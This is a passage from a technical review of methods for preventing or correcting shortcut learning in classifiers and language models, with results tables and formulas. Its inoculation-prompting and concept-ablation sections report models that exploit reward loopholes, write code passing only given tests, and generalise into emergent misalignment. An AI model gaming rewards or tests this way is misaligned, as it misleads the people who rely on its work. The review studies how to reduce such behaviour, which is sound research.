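The damage was clearest with "no answer", where accuracy fell by 36 points under SFT, 11 under KTO and 2.5 under DPO. SFT may have done more damage because it changed the models more. It made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003 and KTO one at 0.000005. Smaller changes would preserve a model's mathematical ability, teach it less about the question-answering data and protect it from a bad pattern. Comparing the methods at matched amounts of change could test this. The study trained every model on contaminated data and measured only accuracy, so it concerns how models acquire misleading patterns, not how to remove them.

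### CURE

Kocak and colleagues' method, CURE, modifies a model's representations during training to target conceptual shortcuts, such as a link between reviews about food and a positive label. It is related to the concept erasure described earlier, but uses small neural networks instead of a formula.

It first needs concept labels. GPT-4o names the main concept of each review in one word, such as "plot", and merges similar concepts. Reviews about the concepts that best predict the label form the biased training set, and those about the least predictive concepts form the balanced test set. Training then has four steps:

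1. Freeze the pretrained model, take its vector x for each review and train a classifier to predict the concept from x.
2. Train a content extractor φ to hide the concept from that classifier. At the same time, train a reversal network ρ to reconstruct x from φ(x), so that the extractor keeps the other information.
3. Train a debiasing network ψ to give the original vector x and the stripped vector φ(x) similar outputs.
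4. Train the sentiment classifier on ψ(x), together with ψ.

The extractor's loss is

L = KL(predicted concepts ‖ uniform) + w ‖ρ(φ(x)) − x‖²

The KL term is smallest when the concept classifier finds every concept equally likely (leaving aside a temperature setting), and w sets the importance of reconstruction. The debiasing network's loss is

L_remove = max(0, 1 − cos(ψ(x), ψ(φ(x))) − M)

where a smaller margin M demands greater similarity. An alternative loss pushes the two outputs apart to strengthen the concept, for cases where the correlation will still hold when the model is in use.

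These are the accuracies on the balanced test sets, in percent. The first three models are encoders, and the last is autoregressive.

| Model | Film reviews (IMDB), ordinary | With CURE | Business reviews (Yelp), ordinary | With CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.7 | 84.0 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| MPNet | 79.3 | 81.5 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | 78.8 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 70.7 | 73.8 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

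Kocak and colleagues highlight a ten-point gain on IMDB in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but that was for RoBERTa. DistilBERT gained about two points and MPNet about one. CURE adds roughly 3 million parameters, and training took about 59 milliseconds per example. Removing the reversal network sometimes reduced accuracy sharply. RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp fell from 91.5% to 79.8% without it, probably because the extractor discarded useful content along with the concept.

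The evidence for unlearning is weak because the test reviews are about different concepts from the training reviews. A model that had learned "food means positive" might never be tested on a negative review about food. The test is a useful measure of how well the classifier transfers to other subjects, but it doesn't directly measure reliance on the shortcut.

The concept could also survive training. The extractor is trained against only one fixed classifier, so a new probe might still find the concept, and the reconstruction term favors keeping it in some recoverable form. In the last step, ψ trains on the biased data with the ordinary classification loss, which could restore the shortcut. Kocak and colleagues also analyze which words influence the prediction for one short sentence, but they don't train a new probe or test whether the shortcut returns.

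### When one shortcut replaces another

Data often contain several shortcuts, and removing one may strengthen another. Li and colleagues showed this with UrbanCars. The table gives accuracy on images distributed as in training, then how many percentage points accuracy drops when a cue is misleading.

| Training | Shortcuts labelled | Accuracy | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
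|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last layer only | Background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO with background labels made the network rely less on the background but more than doubled the damage from a misleading object. The network still did better than before when both the background and the object were misleading.

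Gradient starvation may explain this. Once training makes the background less useful, the other features receive more gradient, and the nearby object may be easier to learn than the car. The contests between features in Qwen3-1.7B suggest the same could happen in language models. If balancing a dataset removes the language shortcut but leaves formality perfectly correlated with the label, the model will tend to learn either formality or the intended feature, whichever is stronger.

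Labelling both shortcuts largely avoided the trade-off but somewhat reduced accuracy on the usual distribution. Discarding images to balance the data for both shortcuts reduced it further, to 71%, because only 0.25% of images had two misleading cues and equal groups would keep about 1% of the data. Li and colleagues' method trains several last layers, each on images with one cue altered, and another classifier that sets the weight given to each layer. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. The method doesn't need shortcut labels for each image, but the developer must know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

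Zhao and colleagues designed MiMu for shortcuts that nobody has identified. It trains two copies of the same transformer, a source model and a target model. The source model's loss includes an added squared-error penalty to discourage overconfident mistakes. The target model learns from the labels and the source model's output probabilities. While training the target model, MiMu randomly hides 10% to 20% of that model's attention positions and pulls the remaining attention weights towards the source model's. This is meant to make the target model use more of the input, so that no single cue dominates.

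On images with planted watermarks, MiMu made ViT-Large, an image transformer, less reliant on both background and watermark shortcuts. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with misleading backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with misleading watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. This is direct evidence against the objection, though the model still misclassified about a fifth of the images in each case.

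The results on text are more mixed. With MiMu, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 70.7%, slightly more than with reweighting or product-of-experts training, and its ordinary accuracy hardly changed. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% for non-duplicate pairs but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% for duplicates. Sample reweighting did better on duplicates (89.2%) and nearly as well on non-duplicates (50.6%), but it relied on prior knowledge of the shortcut. Both datasets test forms of word overlap, so they don't show whether MiMu can prevent one textual shortcut from replacing an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues also examined calibration and which words influenced the predictions, but those tests can't show whether the shortcut would return after retraining.

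## What can be done without balanced data?

The repairs in the previous section mostly need examples that conflict with the shortcut, or a reliable way to make them. A developer who has only Spanish code and English prose has no such examples and has to add information from another source, which can be a few extra examples, an instruction, a direction inside the model or an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

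### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Let f be the rule that sorts passages by subject and g the rule that sorts them by language. Both return "code" for Spanish code and "prose" for English prose. For any number n of training passages, their average losses are therefore equal:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Collecting ten times as many passages doesn't change this, and neither does using a validation set from the same source. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes the problem in causal terms. Two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will keep its relation to the label when conditions change. No method that only observes the data can tell the two models apart.

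Training still produces a classifier that follows one rule or the other, usually the one based on the stronger feature, whatever the developer wanted.

### Three kinds of example out of four

The study of contests between features in Qwen3-1.7B also tested a slightly imperfect correlation by adding conflicting examples with the intended labels. Their effect depended on how many there were, not on their share of the data, so a larger dataset may not need more of them.

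Sometimes a developer can find one kind of conflicting example but not the other, such as English code but no Spanish prose. One study trained classifiers on three of the four combinations of two features and tested them on the fourth. Adding the third combination moved nearly every pair of features towards the intended one, by 10 to 20 units of log-odds, and the classifier got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the shortcut was stronger than the intended feature by more than about 12.7 units. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying, and the extra examples barely helped when the shortcut was leetspeak.

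Examples of English prose, English code and Spanish code are still not enough to determine the correct rule. The English code rules out sorting by language alone, but the rule "call it code if it is code or Spanish" fits all three kinds of example and misclassifies Spanish prose.

A developer with no conflicting examples could make the intended feature more blatant, for instance by making every sentence of a lying passage a dramatic lie. In the same study, this moved fine-tuned classifiers towards the weaker feature by about 3.7 units on average. That changed which feature won in 58% of near-ties, but not where one feature led by 10 to 30 units. Probes moved by only 0.22 units.

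### How many bad edits can training tolerate?

Edited copies of the training examples add information because someone has declared that the edit doesn't change the label. Alavi analyses what happens when the edits cover only some of the shortcuts and some of the edits are wrong. In a linear model, an example is classified correctly if

(strength of the intended feature) + (strengths of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − (strengths of uncovered shortcuts that disagree) > 0

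A shortcut counts as covered if the edits randomise it, and its weight then falls to exactly zero. This offers another explanation of why removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose the strengths are 2 for a car, 1.5 for the background and 3 for a nearby object. When only the object is misleading, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the network is right. If edits cover the background, the total drops to −1 and the network is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the object. When both cues are misleading, covering the background raises the total from −2.5 to −1, but the network is still wrong. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as coverage grows, although accuracy on other groups can.

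An edit is wrong if it changes the content but keeps the old label. For example, an editor asked to translate Spanish code might return an English description of what the code does, still labelled "code". Let p be how often the intended feature indicates the right label, and suppose that one uncovered shortcut is right with probability ρ. Training then tolerates a share of wrong edits up to

δ* = (p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

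Wrong edits make the intended feature less reliable in the edited data. The limit is the share of wrong edits at which the intended feature becomes no more reliable than the shortcut. If the intended feature is right 95% of the time before any wrong edits (p = 0.95), the limit is 17% for a shortcut that is right 80% of the time and 6% for one that is right 90% of the time. If the edits cover every shortcut, the limit is 50%.

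The limit doesn't apply when the remaining shortcut is right on every training example and the model fits the data perfectly. Suppose all the code is terse, all the prose is wordy and nobody has edited for length. If a wrong edit labels terse prose as "code", the example looks like any other terse prose, so a model that fits it will misclassify terse prose in general. In Alavi's simulation, one wrong edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance for wrong edits.

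Alavi also proposes a way to find the edits. A captioning model describes images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, along with images that it gets right with confidence. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses about context and discards those that describe the object itself. This last step adds information that the data lacks about which properties are only context. On two image benchmarks, the method beat methods that use shortcut labels when it had exact edits from a library. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. These results measure the accuracy of image classifiers, so they don't show whether the networks stopped using the shortcuts internally.

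### Naming the intended feature

It is often easier to tell the model what the labels mean. In the feature contests, an instruction naming one of the two features replaced the neutral prompt, while the training examples stayed the same. One such prompt contained instructions to classify passages by how many specific numeric figures they used and to ignore every other property, along with a description of what each label meant.

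Fine-tuning then moved towards the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of a pair and a named feature. A named feature that had been losing usually gained ground, but it could still lose if the gap was wide. Some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, lost ground when named, perhaps because they had little room to gain. In Qwen3.6-27B, the instructions worked even for hard features such as lying.

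The information comes from the model's existing understanding of the words in the instruction. A larger model may follow the instruction well enough to answer most of the training examples correctly from the start, which would leave little gradient to learn a shortcut from. This could explain the better results at 27 billion parameters, but the study doesn't test it.

Naming the feature had little effect on probes, even those applied to hidden states computed with the instruction before the passage, because the instruction barely changes how the model represents the passage. Naming a feature can prevent a classifier from learning to rely on a shortcut, but there is no sign that it removes any information. The developer has to be able to describe the intended feature but doesn't need to know what the shortcut is.

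### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach and names the behaviour that the model should not learn. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues described it in separate 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds a line to the training prompts telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then fine-tunes it on the original answers. The developer leaves this line out when the model is in use.

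Tan and colleagues demonstrate this with training answers that are all in Spanish and all in capitals. During training, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When the trained model was tested without it, the model answered in English but still in capitals. They also used the method to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.

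Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. The slope of the loss, −(1 − p), shows how this could work. If the model would give a Spanish answer with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the developer can add the instruction to shrink the slope's magnitude from 0.99 to 0.1.

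Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings. In one, the training data contained programs that worked only on the given test cases. In another, a model had to judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and mentions of ambience were a misleading cue. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without a substantial loss of the intended abilities. Instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better against learning it. This supports the explanation from Tan and colleagues, and it suggests that an instruction that does not elicit the behaviour will give little protection.

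Inoculation doesn't stop the model from learning to produce the behaviour when a prompt asks for it. In the reward-hacking study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model whose prompt permitted the hacks kept exploiting the loopholes in training, although its wider misbehaviour fell sharply. Inoculation therefore prevents the behaviour from spreading to ordinary prompts without removing it, and a later prompt that resembles the training instruction could presumably bring it back.

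It also seems a poor fit for the classifier of code and prose. If the model is told to answer by language, it can get every training example right by obeying, which leaves no gradient for learning to recognise code either. The Spanish answers in capitals don't have this problem, because an instruction about language doesn't make the capitals any easier to predict. The developer also has to know the shortcut well enough to describe it.

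### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Instead of describing the shortcut in words, a developer can block its representation while the model trains. Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Search the model's hidden states for candidate directions, using either principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most, or a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each state down into a few active features out of a large set.
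2. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that stand for unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the model on the original data while subtracting each hidden state's component along the selected directions.
4. Stop the subtraction and use the model normally.

The person who selects the directions in step 2 supplies the missing information. With a perfect skew, the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes mixes language with subject, so it can't serve as the direction for language. That direction has to come from other text or from a tool already trained on such text.

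A simple case shows why the effect can last after the subtraction stops. Let u be the unit vector for Spanish, and let w be the weights of a unit that reads the hidden state h. During training, the unit receives

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The gradient for w is a scalar multiple of h′, which is perpendicular to u, so every update to w is also perpendicular to u. When the Spanish component returns in step 4, the change fine-tuning made to w doesn't respond to it. This is exact only for plain gradient descent in a layer that takes h′ directly as input. Adam's rescaling can tilt the update so that it is no longer perpendicular to u.

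By the same calculation, if w already responded to u before fine-tuning, the blocked training leaves that response in place. The method prevents fine-tuning from creating a new link between the shortcut and the answer, but it doesn't remove one learned in pretraining. It also removes part of the intended feature if that feature's direction overlaps with the shortcut's.

Casademunt and colleagues report success on three fine-tuning tasks. Two were multiple-choice tasks with a misleading correlation in the training data. The models moved towards the intended way of answering without seeing any examples that broke the correlation. In the third task, on emergent misalignment, the method cut misaligned answers tenfold without harming performance on the training task.

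### Finding the shortcut tokens after training

Someone who receives a finished model may not have its training data or know which shortcuts it uses. *Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called Shortcut Guardrail. It starts with gradient-based attribution, which uses the gradient of the model's output to estimate how much each input token affects the answer. In a biased model, the tokens with high attribution scores tend to include the shortcuts.

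The method then trains a LoRA module, a small set of low-rank matrices added to the model's weights. The training objective rewards the model for representing a text similarly whether or not an individual token is hidden. Li and colleagues report that when the test data differed from the training data, the corrected model had better overall and worst-group accuracy than the uncorrected model in sentiment classification, toxicity detection and natural language inference. It also maintained its performance on data similar to the training data.

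The method assumes that no single token should decide the answer, so it can be used without knowing the particular shortcut. This assumption is reasonable for an actor's name in a film review, since many other words usually show the reviewer's opinion, but less reasonable for "not" in a short sentence. The method also does little against the Spanish shortcut, because hiding one Spanish word leaves all the others.

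Attribution scores can mislead too. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) warns that gradient-based attributions can be unstable and that small changes to the input can alter them without changing the prediction. A shortcut might therefore receive a low score and go uncorrected. If the add-on module stays separate from the original weights, as LoRA allows, switching it off restores the original model. The method is therefore better described as compensating for the shortcut than as removing it.

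### Averaging over edited inputs

Counterfactual test-time augmentation, the method that Matton and colleagues developed, leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers one at a time. Another model edits the input so that the shortcut takes each of its possible values in turn, and the corrected answer is a weighted average of the original model's answers:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the text x after an edit that sets the shortcut to s, M is the model's probability of "positive", and the weights wₛ sum to 1. If the edits change only the shortcut, and the weights don't depend on the shortcut in the original text, the average doesn't depend on that shortcut either.

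The best weights are the probabilities of each shortcut value given the content, P(s | content), in the training data. The average is then exactly the probability of "positive" given the content alone. These weights depend on the training data, which the user of a finished model rarely has. Matton and colleagues therefore estimate them from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text as a piece of writing:

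wₛ(x) = P(τ(x, s)) / Σₜ P(τ(x, t))

where t runs over all the values of the shortcut. This gives the best weights if the model's text probabilities match the training data and the edited versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. An edit that makes a text longer or clumsier violates the second condition.

Equal weights are simpler. Under the log-odds formula from the start of the report, they rank examples in the same order as the best weights do, so they give the same AUROC, but the probabilities themselves can be far off. In the mathematics task, users can also say that they are unsure. That remark and "I think this solution is correct" each follow 2.5% of incorrect solutions and 47.5% of correct ones. The formula then gives these probabilities that a solution is correct:

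| Content alone | With "incorrect" | With "correct" or "unsure" | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 68% | 45% | 10% |
| 30% | 2% | 89% | 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 11% | 98% | 69% | 70% |
| 95% | 50% | 99.7% | 83% | 95% |

With equal weights, a solution that is probably wrong gets a score of 60%. In this training set, the "unsure" remark is as strong a sign of a correct solution as "I think this solution is correct", so rewriting every remark to "unsure" would make the model far too confident in the solutions.

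Select-CTTA chooses between the two kinds of weights without using labels. It uses the estimated weights only if the shortcut has a noticeable effect, the weights don't pile up on one edit, and they vary with the content in the expected direction. These are the average AUROCs of the six fine-tuned models when the test reversed the shortcut:

| Method | Mathematics, loss on all tokens | Mathematics, loss on label only | Occupation, loss on all tokens | Occupation, loss on label only |
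|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

On occupation, the correction nearly matches balanced fine-tuning. In mathematics, it does better than balanced fine-tuning when the loss covers every token and clearly worse when the loss covers only the label. Matton and colleagues suggest that the estimated weights can beat balanced training because they contain extra evidence about the label. A model trained on skewed data assigns a higher probability to "I think this solution is incorrect" after a solution that looks wrong, so the text probabilities also carry information about whether the solution is correct. Training only on the label does less to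 teach a model this relation, and for models trained that way the estimated weights did worse than equal weights.

The gap of 0.115 in the label-only mathematics column may reflect gradient starvation. Averaging can cancel the influence of the user's opinion, but it can't add mathematical skill that the model didn't learn because the opinion was so useful in training. With equal weights, the models trained on all tokens were also poorly calibrated. They ranked solutions fairly well but were right only 52% of the time at the usual threshold of 50%, much as expected from the worked example.

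Select-CTTA also helped the six models as released, without the skewed fine-tuning. It raised their AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 on the reversed mathematics test, but only from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupation, where they relied less on gender. The correction lowers performance when the shortcut still holds. On mathematics data that matched the skewed training data, it reduced the score of the models trained on all tokens from 0.961 to 0.725.

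Claude Opus edited the biographies by changing names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and Claude Sonnet checked the results. The same procedure produced some of the test biographies, which may have made them easier to edit than biographies from elsewhere.

This method only compensates for the shortcut. The model's weights don't change, so the shortcut returns whenever someone queries the model without the edits. The user has to know the shortcut and all its values, but doesn't need labelled data or access to the model's weights. Equal weighting doesn't require text probabilities either.

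The optimality proofs and the log-odds formula don't cover the Spanish-code classifier. If that classifier uses only language, it gives "code" a probability near 1 for the Spanish version of any passage and near 0 for the English version. Averaging the two with equal weights then gives about one half, whether the passage is code or prose.
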